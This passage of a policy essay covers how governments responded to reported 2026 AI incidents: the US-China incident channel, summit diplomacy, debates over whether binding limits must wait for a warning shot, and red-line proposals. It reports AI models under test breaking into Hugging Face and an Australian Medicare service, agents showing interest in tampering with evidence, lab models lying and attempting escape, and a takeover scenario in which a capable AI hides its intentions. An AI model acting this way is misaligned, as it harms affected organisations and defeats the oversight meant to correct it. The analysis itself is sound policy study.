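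Rule-makers in a hurry can also leave out the people who will live with the rules. After the financial crisis, institutions dominated by rich countries wrote much of the new regulation, and poorer countries hurt by the crisis had little say. Wilkinson and colleagues think this helped entrench inequalities that still exist.

Scheduled reviews more often fail by producing no decision, as recent meetings under the NPT and the BWC did. Frequent meetings can make delay easier, because governments can leave a dispute for the next session. Reviews can also produce a series of small changes while the rules still don't cover the main danger. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, the limits on CFCs fell to zero on schedule while gaps in monitoring remained.

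## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's AI models had broken into another company while OpenAI was testing them. Sixty-six days later, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. This looks like a faster version of what happened after Chernobyl, but the two governments had been talking about AI before July and have published very little detail about their agreement. It is also too early to judge the full response. Less than five months have passed since the July disclosure, whereas the Additional Protocol came almost six years after the discoveries in Iraq.

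### Two break-ins by models under test

The company in the July disclosure was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. A second incident happened in June but became public later. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Its prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

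The Hugging Face incident fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well, because it was sudden and unusual and suggested that greater harm was possible in future. It was not a revealed violation, since no international rule forbade companies from letting a model do this.

The Medicare breach raises the more obvious international problem because an American company's model entered an Australian government system. Australian officials did not know about the breach for about three months, until the company told them, whereas Sweden could detect Chernobyl's fallout for itself.

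### Companies and national governments

AI companies could respond without anyone's consent. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for eleven days from 20 September after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). By mid-October it had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These disclosures gave governments information they might not otherwise have had. But a company can end a pause whenever it likes and chooses which failures to report. After Three Mile Island, American reactor operators went further by submitting to inspections by their own institute, INPO.

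Australia was planning tougher national measures by November, while the United States acted against a different danger, Chinese AI. On 16 November its Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side in talks with China, argued that keeping a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chip restrictions may slow a rival, but they do not change how an American company tests its own models, and both incidents began in such tests.

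### AI diplomacy before the incidents

Governments had started making agreements on AI almost three years earlier. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration in England. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to keep meeting. The main change in the preceding year was in the technology. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and prominent researchers had begun to warn publicly about more powerful successors. No break-in or accident on the scale of the 2026 incidents had prompted the declaration.

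The declaration contained no binding duties, and later meetings did not steadily strengthen it. Governments met again in Seoul in 2024 and in Paris in 2025, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the joint statement. Regular meetings could keep AI on the agenda but could not resolve disagreements between governments.

The United States and China also held separate government talks on AI. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva the following May. In November 2024, at a summit in Peru, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of checking compliance, but it dealt with one of the gravest possible uses of AI before any accident had shown the danger.

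Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI safety in Beijing in May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported Bessent's statement that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep hostile non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent also thought that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. The summit therefore settled that the governments would work together on AI safety, at least against misuse by third parties, but Bessent's account does not include an agreement by either government to warn the other about accidents with its own country's models.

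On 17 July, four days before the Hugging Face disclosure, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards for AI at a conference in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). By 24 July Trump had said that he and Xi would discuss AI. The disclosure may have prompted this remark, but China's response referred to an earlier agreement. Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said China was willing to carry out the "important consensus" the leaders had already reached on AI.

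### The September agreement

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York to prepare for Xi's state visit to Washington. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amounted to national security threats. The meeting was mainly about trade. An official Chinese news report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026), mentions AI in the headline but covers it in only one short sentence at the end.

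The governments announced an agreement five days later. The White House published its version late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its version the next day in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh.

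The two texts match closely on substance. Both provide for a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Both refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that the governments already counted an earlier conversation as part of the dialogue. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

According to the White House, both leaders agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI, but the Chinese text refers only to AI. The difference could matter if officials have to decide which systems the incident channel covers. "Super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, which might exclude the 2026 models that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare service. The White House evidently also uses the term for current technology, but neither government has published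 a definition.

Officials from the two countries also described the dialogue's purpose differently. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the leaders had agreed to use their AI dialogue to prevent misuse and abuse, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Bessent later emphasised shared risks and the need to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A government worried about misuse would mainly want to hear about criminals and terrorists, but to prevent a misunderstanding it would also have to hear about accidents, including embarrassing ones in the other country's laboratories.

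Some observers compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Christopher LaRoche also drew on Cold War crisis contacts in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, summarised by EconoTimes. He warned that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. An AI model that accidentally breaks into a foreign network may look much like a government hacker.

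### The Shenzhen meeting

Bessent set out larger ambitions for the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the governments to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's published summary of the September agreement had mentioned neither subject.

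Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI. He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

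The Chinese accounts are narrower. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention guardrails. EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account either, although that account records Trump's support for cooperation on "super intelligence".

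The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement. If his account is accurate, the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons now extends to other major military operations.

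Xinhua's article has nothing on military decisions, so the claim rests on one government's word. The claim is also vague about what a human must do. An officer who chooses a target and orders a strike is involved in the decision, but an officer who has ten seconds to cancel a strike chosen by a computer is arguably involved too. Without an agreed meaning of "involved" or "major", each government could keep its present practices and still claim to comply.

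Two days before the leaders met, the governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue's November meeting, EconoTimes reported. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but Xinhua's article does not mention the dialogue. It is unclear whether the governments regard the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

### Trump's opposition to global rules

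On the day he endorsed minimum guardrails, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" or anything else that would stifle the technology. He called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

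The two positions are less contradictory than they sound, because a dialogue and an alert line between two governments leave American companies free to build what they like, while global rules might restrict them. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, made this distinction immediately after the September agreement. He wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control". The United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI, as Stan reported.

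Kratsios warned against the steps that would usually come next in deepening an agreement. The American position would have to change before the incident channel could become a treaty run through an international agency, like the early-warning treaty that followed Chernobyl. China is more favourable to international rules in principle, but its government has published no more detail about the channel than the White House has.

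### How much the agreement adds

The September agreement adds promises to talk and to set up a communication line. It sets no limits on AI systems and gives nobody a right to inspect. The Early Notification Convention of 1986 is the most similar older agreement, because it also deals with warnings and was also fairly shallow.

| Feature | Early Notification Convention, 1986 | US-China incident channel, 2026 |
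|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A release of radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety | None published |
| Duty to report | Immediate, and binding in law | None published, though Bessent expects prompt warnings |
| Office | The IAEA and national contact points | No published office or staff |
| Contents of a warning | A list of facts about the accident and the release | None published |
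| Means of checking | None in the convention, but other countries can detect fallout | None published |
| Whom it binds | States that join | Two governments, and only politically |

The governments may have agreed on some of these details in private, since military and intelligence officials might not want to reveal exactly which incidents they would report. But a secret threshold gives other countries no protection, and outsiders cannot tell whether either government is respecting it. In November Bessent still said the countries were establishing the channel, so it may not have been ready for use.

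By the count used for the older cases, the agreement came two months after the shock, compared with five for the Chernobyl conventions. This speed fits the earlier pattern, in which governments agree quickly to measures that demand little of them. They had no treaty to draft or ratify and needed no other government's consent. The United States itself had proposed the alert system, and the company behind both incidents was American. That is an unusual start, since the Soviet Union in 1986 and Iraq in 1991 had to be pressed to reveal anything. Still, proposing an alert system is a much smaller step than accepting limits on one's own industry.

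The depth gained so far is close to zero by Downs and colleagues' measure, because the American and Chinese governments could already telephone each other and probably would have in a serious emergency. A permanent line with trained staff could save hours and reduce the risk of a panicked reaction, but only if officials know when to use it and believe what they hear. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. He warned that distrust could hold back even this, according to EconoTimes.

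The Medicare breach shows two gaps that a working channel between Washington and Beijing would leave. The channel would not have warned Australia, because it connects only those two governments. A government can also report only what it knows, and the published texts do not require companies to tell their own governments about incidents. If OpenAI's model had entered a Chinese government system in June and the company had again waited until September, American officials might have had nothing to pass on.

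### Did the incidents cause the agreement?

The best evidence that the incidents mattered is the difference between what the governments discussed in May and what they announced in September. In May, Bessent spoke of hostile groups exploiting powerful models. By September, the governments wanted to alert each other to incidents, and Bessent later said these would include serious incidents involving a country's own models. The Hugging Face disclosure had revealed this kind of danger between May and September. The Medicare breach is less likely to have contributed to the change, because the Australian government itself did not know about it until the month of the agreement.

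Officials do not appear to have made this connection publicly. The passages on AI in the American and Chinese announcements give no reason for the incident channel and do not mention either break-in. Nor do the reported remarks of Bessent, Kratsios and Wang. The incidents may still have mattered. The White House had little reason to advertise an American company's failure while negotiating with China, America's main rival, and officials are often vague about what prompted a security measure. But after SARS and the discoveries in Iraq, officials left clearer evidence of what had prompted them to act.

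The content of the agreement also only partly supports the view that the incidents led to it. The Additional Protocol addressed specific failures at Tuwaitha. A line for incident alerts addresses the 2026 incidents in a general way, but it has no published rule on testing, containing models or how soon a company must report a break-in. Governments responding mainly to the incidents might have been expected to address at least one of these.

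Bessent himself cited AI's growing capability, saying on 10 November that "as SI advances" the two countries would need to manage new kinds of risk. The talks in May had also concerned the most powerful models, and greater capability is the most likely explanation for Bletchley. However, capability is hard to separate from the incidents as a cause, because a much weaker model could not have carried out the break-ins. The incidents may have persuaded officials that the abilities they had read about in test results were real.

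Pressure was also growing within the industry. A week after the Hugging Face disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report on the agreement, says it came after weeks of such calls from people in technology and politics. The incidents may have affected governments indirectly by making these appeals more persuasive. But the governments agreed only to talk and to warn each other, which fell short of the slowdown the companies' leaders had called for.

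Ordinary summit diplomacy explains much of the rest. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November, and both needed results from each meeting that they could present as progress. At the September summit they also agreed to speed up a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces and to continue work on a new trade board, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen, of a research institute in Beijing, saw these steps as an effort to make the stability of the relationship last longer. An AI incident channel fits easily into such a package and resembles the military memorandum, which had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

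Without the July disclosure, the two governments would probably still have announced some form of AI dialogue in September. They had agreed in May to work on guardrails, China was asking for more cooperation, and the leaders needed something to announce at their summit. It is less certain that they would have announced the incident channel. Nothing reported from the May talks hinted at it, and the disclosure gave officials a concrete example of what it would be for. The case resembles SARS in this respect, but WHO had drafts to work from, while the United States and China do not seem to have had a detailed text on AI incidents ready when the shock came.

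Trump and Xi's next chance to add detail will be the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they expect to meet for the fourth time this year. AI will have to compete for their attention there with the tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

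## Must AI agreements wait for an incident? The arguments

The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 puts no limit on the AI that either country may build. People who study AI policy disagree about whether binding limits must wait for something worse than the break-ins of that year. The argument that they must, and that waiting for an incident will work, rests on five claims:

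- Governments and companies now have strong reasons to avoid binding rules.
- Only visible harm from AI will change those reasons.
- Governments will survive the harm with enough time and capacity left to respond.
- Investigators will be able to trace it to AI.
- Governments will respond by restraining AI.

If the claims about incentives are right, governments will not reach a deep agreement before an incident. That would still be a poor reason to wait for one, because the incident might come too late, have no clear cause or push governments to develop AI faster. Several of the writers below expect governments to act slowly but still think it reckless to count on a disaster.

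### Chatham House's case for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues make the fullest case for the importance of a crisis in a March 2026 paper for Chatham House, a policy institute in London. They think the present politics of AI makes binding international rules nearly impossible. The United States can regulate its AI companies at home whenever it likes, so it has little reason to bind them by treaty. China will not accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models' weights, the numbers set in training that are needed to run a model. Most other governments depend on technology or investment from these two countries and worry about losing it.

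Governments also know much less about AI than the companies do. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for two years. Wilkinson and colleagues estimate that the leading companies spend more than that in a week. They think better summits cannot change any of this but a crisis might, because it would leave less time for delay, weaken the governments and companies that normally block agreement, and make doing nothing worse than cooperating. Their examples include AI failures that freeze financial markets, an autonomous weapon that attacks the wrong target, and a system that escapes its operators' control.

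Four factors decide whether a crisis leads to good rules. People must first see it as a shared threat and not as one company's mistake. Someone must also have authority that others accept. When the WannaCry attack disabled computers in British hospitals, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new, but its technical skill allowed it to coordinate the response. Governments then need an existing channel to act through. WannaCry changed little internationally because no institution had the job of dealing with it. Lastly, the main parties' interests must stay aligned long enough for reforms to last. In 2008 every large economy had a reason to cooperate because their banks were all failing at once, whereas the pandemic divided governments.

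By this reasoning, an AI failure that shut down banks in America, China and Europe on the same day would have a good chance of producing lasting rules, while an engineered virus of uncertain origin would have a poor chance. Wilkinson and colleagues do not hope for either event, and they describe preparing for a crisis as "explicitly second-best" to reaching agreement in advance. They also point to climate change as a danger that has never produced an adequate response.

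### Is visible harm the only thing that changes incentives?

Older agreements only partly support the claim that an incident is necessary. European governments would probably not have given inspectors wider access without the discoveries in Iraq. But in 1992 the parties to the Montreal Protocol brought forward the end of CFCs, and in 2016 they restricted HFCs, both without a disaster, because substitutes and money for poorer countries had made agreement easier. AI agreements could also deepen without an incident. If engineers found a reliable way to check how a company had trained a model without seeing its weights, China would lose one of its main reasons for refusing inspection.

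Events in 2026 also count against the idea that governments will ignore AI until people die. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a July meeting, described the two countries as moving apart. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that by mid-September, concern about a possible catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. That month, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

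In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, written for fellow lawyers, Koh and Walton (2026) treat AI company leaders' warnings about the danger as reason enough for urgent work on international rules.

Still, none of this produced a binding international limit. After a meeting at the White House, technology executives signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). The break-ins and the warnings were enough to get governments talking about AI safety, but it is still unclear whether governments will accept expensive duties without greater harm. The narrower claim that they will not is much easier to defend.

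### What a useful warning would have to be like

Another objection to hoping for a helpful incident is that the right kind may never happen. Researchers who want an immediate halt to work on more capable AI list eight criteria the incident would have to meet. It must be likely, and early enough for a response to matter. It must be visceral, meaning that it makes a strong impression, as well as sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI and turn against AI development as a result, and someone must have a suitable policy ready.

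The researchers applied most of these criteria to several kinds of disaster. The table summarises how two of them fare.

| Criterion | Pandemic started with AI's help | AI-assisted attack on vital infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible | Very likely |
| Timely | Doubtful, since it could overwhelm governments while AI development continued | Probably |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
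| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful, since attacks may get worse gradually |
| Unexpected | Yes | Only if the damage or the AI's skill is surprising |
| Attributed to AI | Doubtful | Fairly easy |
| Backlash against AI | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Response available | Depends on preparation | Depends on preparation |

A pandemic would get the world's attention, but proving that AI had helped to start it would be hard. A virus designed with AI might look no different from any other, so the best evidence would be the attacker's conversations with a chatbot. The company might have deleted them, because companies may keep conversations for long only if their safeguards flag them as dangerous, and safeguards too weak to stop the attacker might also fail to flag anything. If the company still had the records, it might be reluctant to hand them over and reveal its part in the disaster. Investigators would also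 have to connect the conversations with the outbreak, which would be harder if the attacker had spread the questions over several accounts and models. A careful attacker would run a downloaded model on a private computer, which would leave no records with any company.

Even with proof, the public might not turn against AI. Laboratories would probably be using AI to develop treatments for the same disease, and governments might decide they needed more AI. Governments could also respond with sensible measures that don't restrain AI, such as better ventilation, stockpiles of masks and monitoring of waste water.

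In 2015 a cyberattack cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The operator shut down the pipeline, and drivers queued for petrol. The attack in Ukraine was technically more sophisticated, but the American one made a stronger impression on the public, apparently because it disrupted many people's daily routines.

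AI systems can now do much of the work of a cyberattack, and the speed of these systems can reveal their use. Investigators of a breach at nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 found code changes that appeared too quickly for a human programmer to have made them. But if attacks become slightly worse each month, people may get used to them and never demand change. The most obvious remedy is also to use more AI. When Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that attackers had used its model Claude for a largely automated campaign, the company argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence.

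The researchers conclude that there may be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response. This conclusion depends on their counting only a halt to the development of the most capable AI as adequate. Their criteria are stricter than a more modest agreement would require. The discovery of Iraq's weapons programme injured nobody, and the ozone findings of 1988 were measurements presented at a press conference, yet both led to much deeper agreements.

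The Hugging Face break-in met the same criteria fairly well. It was sudden and came early, and nobody disputed that AI was responsible. It also strengthened calls to slow AI development. But few people outside the industry felt any effect, and governments had no draft agreement ready. These two gaps may explain the shallow result, but one case cannot prove it.

### Why a survivable disaster might teach the wrong lesson

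In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, add a more basic reason for doubt. They believe that an AI far more capable than people would not make a clumsy attempt to take control and then let its makers shut it down. Any disaster that humanity survives will therefore probably come from a much weaker system, and people will draw conclusions about weaker systems. If a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could reply that the chatbot was too stupid to notice the trick and that the answer is a more intelligent one.

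The danger also may not grow in visible steps. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI a tenth of the way to such abilities does not destroy a tenth of the planet. They recall that around 2010 people sometimes predicted that the world would take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. Both had happened in laboratory tests by August 2025, when they wrote, and they describe the reaction as "a collective shrug".

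COVID-19 is their main historical example. Scientists could not rule out a laboratory accident as its cause, which seemed an ideal reason to ban the riskiest experiments that make viruses more dangerous. They think such research has little benefit, and only a small number of people do it. Yet they found that it continued largely unrestricted around the world, and they suspect the political quarrel over the pandemic's origin made a ban harder to achieve.

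Their account of public indifference fits 2025 better than 2026, when a break-in at a real company drew a much stronger reaction than the laboratory tests had. Their argument about superintelligent AI also assumes that dangerous systems will be competent enough to hide their intentions until they can win. Some writers dispute this. They expect early systems with harmful goals to be brilliant in some ways and foolish in others, as many intelligent people are, and think one of them will probably act too soon and fail in public. The history of treaties can't settle this, because reactors and viruses don't deliberately hide how dangerous they are.

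### The case that leaders will act without an incident

The AI researcher David Scott Krueger rejects the idea that governments need a disaster before they can reach an agreement on AI. He has followed the subject for more than fifteen years and has seen concern grow steadily, and very quickly since the start of 2026. Job losses could turn voters against AI even if no system ever escaped control. Krueger also thinks that most people have paid little attention to the danger but are not indifferent to it, so open letters and minor incidents can draw much of the attention that others expect a catastrophe to draw.

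Krueger mainly argues that the usual comparisons are wrong. Politicians could wait for a reactor accident or an oil spill because neither was likely to kill them. A single AI failure might kill everyone, including them. Leaders who understood this would treat AI like a possible war with a rival power, which governments prepare for before the first attack. His best parallel is the atomic bomb, whose power governments recognised before anyone had exploded one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, although they could not agree on the details.

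The nuclear comparison is less encouraging than Krueger suggests. The disarmament proposals of 1946 came after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so governments had already seen what the bomb could do. The proposals also failed. The United States wanted international controls in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and tested its own in 1949. Before the first explosion, the American government had responded to the danger by building the weapon as fast as it could, because it feared that Germany would build one first. The American and Soviet governments did not agree on even a partial ban on nuclear tests until 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. That crisis supports Krueger in one respect, since the two governments drew back without anyone firing a nuclear weapon.

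One difference between AI and nuclear weapons helps his argument. A nuclear weapon mainly threatens the country it is aimed at, while an AI system that nobody could control would also threaten the country that built it. A leader who believed this would have a selfish reason to hold back, even without trusting the other side. But leaders would have to believe it first, and in November Trump was still describing AI as almost completely good.

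One reader objected to Krueger on this point, arguing that most people's beliefs are emotional and change much more through vivid experience than through history or abstract predictions. But the experience need not be real, and detailed scenarios, films about autonomous weapons or even video games might have a similar effect without hurting anyone.

Real harm might not change minds much either. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock brought together people who disagreed about the risk of a catastrophe that would end or permanently ruin humanity's future. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause one at about 0.1 percent. They expected to raise this only to 0.25 percent if a series of AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than 10 billion dollars of damage. But people often mispredict their own reactions, and voters who had lived through such events might respond differently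 from forecasters.

### Setting limits in advance

The most organised attempt to get an agreement before an incident is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and a policy group called The Future Society launched at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel or Turing prizes. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a short list of prohibited uses of AI and prohibited behaviours by AI systems, with strong enforcement. Its examples, which the campaign does not insist on, include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without human permission.

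The campaigners want to act before an incident because some harm cannot be undone. A post on the OECD's AI website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, argues that fines and prison sentences may deter ordinary misuse but cannot deter a failure that permanently ends human control. Developers should therefore have to show that a system is safe before they release it, as nuclear plant operators must. The campaigners also expect rivals to accept prohibitions more readily than a common plan. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French centre, argued that countries unable to agree on what to do with AI could at least agree on "what AI must never do", according to HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025).

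The campaign cites treaties including the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol and the 1997 landmine ban as evidence that governments can act in time. Governments agreed to some of these before the worst had happened, but seldom before any harm. The NPT came after Hiroshima, and landmines had injured civilians for decades before the ban. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 are closer parallels, because they banned nuclear weapons from Antarctica and orbit before any state had stationed them there. But those promises were easy to make, since they ruled out plans that few governments were eager to carry out. There seems to be no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute.

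Strict red lines are also difficult mainly because of what countries would have to give up. The post on the OECD's site concedes that developers "probably" cannot prove that today's language models will never cross such a line. Engineers do not understand the models' inner workings well enough, and users keep finding ways around the safeguards. Governments that enforced a strict rule might therefore have to take products off the market that millions of people already use. A line that every government could accept immediately would probably resemble the American and Chinese statement on nuclear launch decisions, which did not require either country to stop anything it was known to be doing.

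The campaign's deadline is less than four weeks away, and governments have not reached the agreement it asked for. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that on 24 November the UN secretary-general was still urging countries to establish safeguards within a year. The delay does not prove that a preventive agreement is impossible, because fifteen months would have been very fast for a binding treaty even after a disaster. Of the older cases, only the Chernobyl conventions were quicker.

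### Preparing for an incident without relying on one

Many people who work on AI safety take a position between waiting for a disaster and assuming that none is needed. They expect incidents to help only those who have prepared for them, and they would prefer a strategy that works even without an incident.

To prepare, governments first have to notice warnings, which requires tests of what new models can do, duties to report incidents, and protected ways for company employees to raise the alarm. They also have to keep a slow series of bad results from coming to seem normal. In experiments by the cognitive scientist Rachit Dubey, people found climate change more urgent when they saw whether a lake had frozen each winter than when they saw a graph of rising temperatures. Public AI safety institutes might apply this by publishing one prominent report every six months on which dangerous abilities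 models have gained, instead of a stream of separate findings.

Explaining an event quickly also matters, because news reports in the first two or three days can determine whether people blame an incident on one bad model or see it as a sign of a wider problem. If investigators had proved early on that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, governments might have agreed to ban the most dangerous experiments, or each might have expanded its own research and made it more secret. The result could have depended on who first offered a convincing explanation and a specific proposal.

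Wilkinson and colleagues similarly advise governments to draft treaties in separate parts, so that negotiators can pick the ones that fit the crisis. They point out that the American draft for restricting HFCs existed years before it was politically possible to adopt the Kigali Amendment. They also recommend rehearsing emergencies and giving the AI safety institutes a formal role in responding to them.

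The Chernobyl conventions support part of this argument, since most of their text was ready before the accident. But preparation could not overcome the American government's determined opposition to the protocol on biological weapons. The protocol was nearly complete, and the government still refused it even after the anthrax letters of 2001.

Preparation can also lead a response in the wrong direction. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the United States responding to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by overthrowing the government of Iraq in 2003, though Iraq was largely unconnected to the attacks. Some American officials had already wanted to overthrow that government, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that politicians might use a small AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence. But officials who want a faster arms race could also prepare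 to use the same disaster.

### How AI differs from the older dangers

The older cases are an imperfect guide because AI incidents are harder for outsiders to investigate. Other countries could detect Chernobyl's fallout and illegal CFC-11 with their own instruments, but most of the evidence about an AI failure may be in the developer's records. Even with full access, investigators of a market crash might struggle to decide whether to blame the model, the bank that used it or a hacker who manipulated it. The AI system may also interfere with the investigation. *Do not accept*, a campaign page that quotes Reuters, reports that one in five agents in the Hugging Face incident showed interest in tampering with evidence.

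Private ownership makes it harder for an AI incident to produce a deeper agreement. Governments ran the Chernobyl reactor and Iraq's weapons programme, so diplomats could put their demands directly to those responsible. Outside China, private companies make most of the important decisions about advanced AI, and a company that discovers an alarming failure may expect stricter rules if it tells anyone. Customers may also resist stricter rules. If hospitals and banks depend on a model that has caused harm, governments will be tempted to accept a quick repair and keep it running. A few large companies are easier to regulate than thousands of small ones, which helped with CFCs. But DuPont could expect to sell the replacements, while a company told to stop building more capable models has no obvious substitute to sell.

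AI also changes faster than governments negotiate. If governments had started work on an inspection agreement when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and taken the same 70 months as the Additional Protocol, they would adopt it in September 2028. By then, companies might have stopped using the kind of training that inspectors were looking for. Delay mattered less after the 1986 reactor accident, because most of the reactors running that year had changed little when governments finished the Convention on Nuclear Safety eight years later.

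Irreversible harm from AI would differ even more from past accidents. Reactor safety improved after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima because engineers survived each accident, found out what had failed and changed other plants. If an AI system copied itself onto computers around the world and resisted removal, there might be no second chance to get the rules right. Nobody knows how likely this is, but even a small probability weakens the case for waiting to learn from accidents, because waiting brings better information but risks harm with no upper limit.

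Finally, an AI incident can make people want more AI. A cyberattack by an AI system gives every government a reason to acquire a better system for defence. That reason may be sound, because AI can find and repair flaws before attackers use them. Chernobyl, by contrast, gave governments no reason to build more reactors for protection. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 may be a closer parallel. It alarmed Americans partly because a rocket that could launch a satellite might also carry a nuclear warhead. Within a year Congress had passed a large programme of spending on education, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, had tripled. Bessent makes a similar argument for keeping America's lead over Chinese AI.

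## Building review dates and incident triggers into an AI agreement

Governments that do not want to rely on a disaster to prompt action can write review dates and incident triggers into an agreement from the start. The agreement would then require them to reconsider their limits on set dates, and to act sooner if a listed incident occurs. Review dates are hard to choose for AI because so much can change between meetings.

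### How far AI moves between two reviews

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had gained about 6 points a year. At the recent rate, the best models would gain about 56 points between meetings if the parties to an AI agreement met every four years, the longest gap the Montreal Protocol allows between assessments, and about 7 points if they met every six months.

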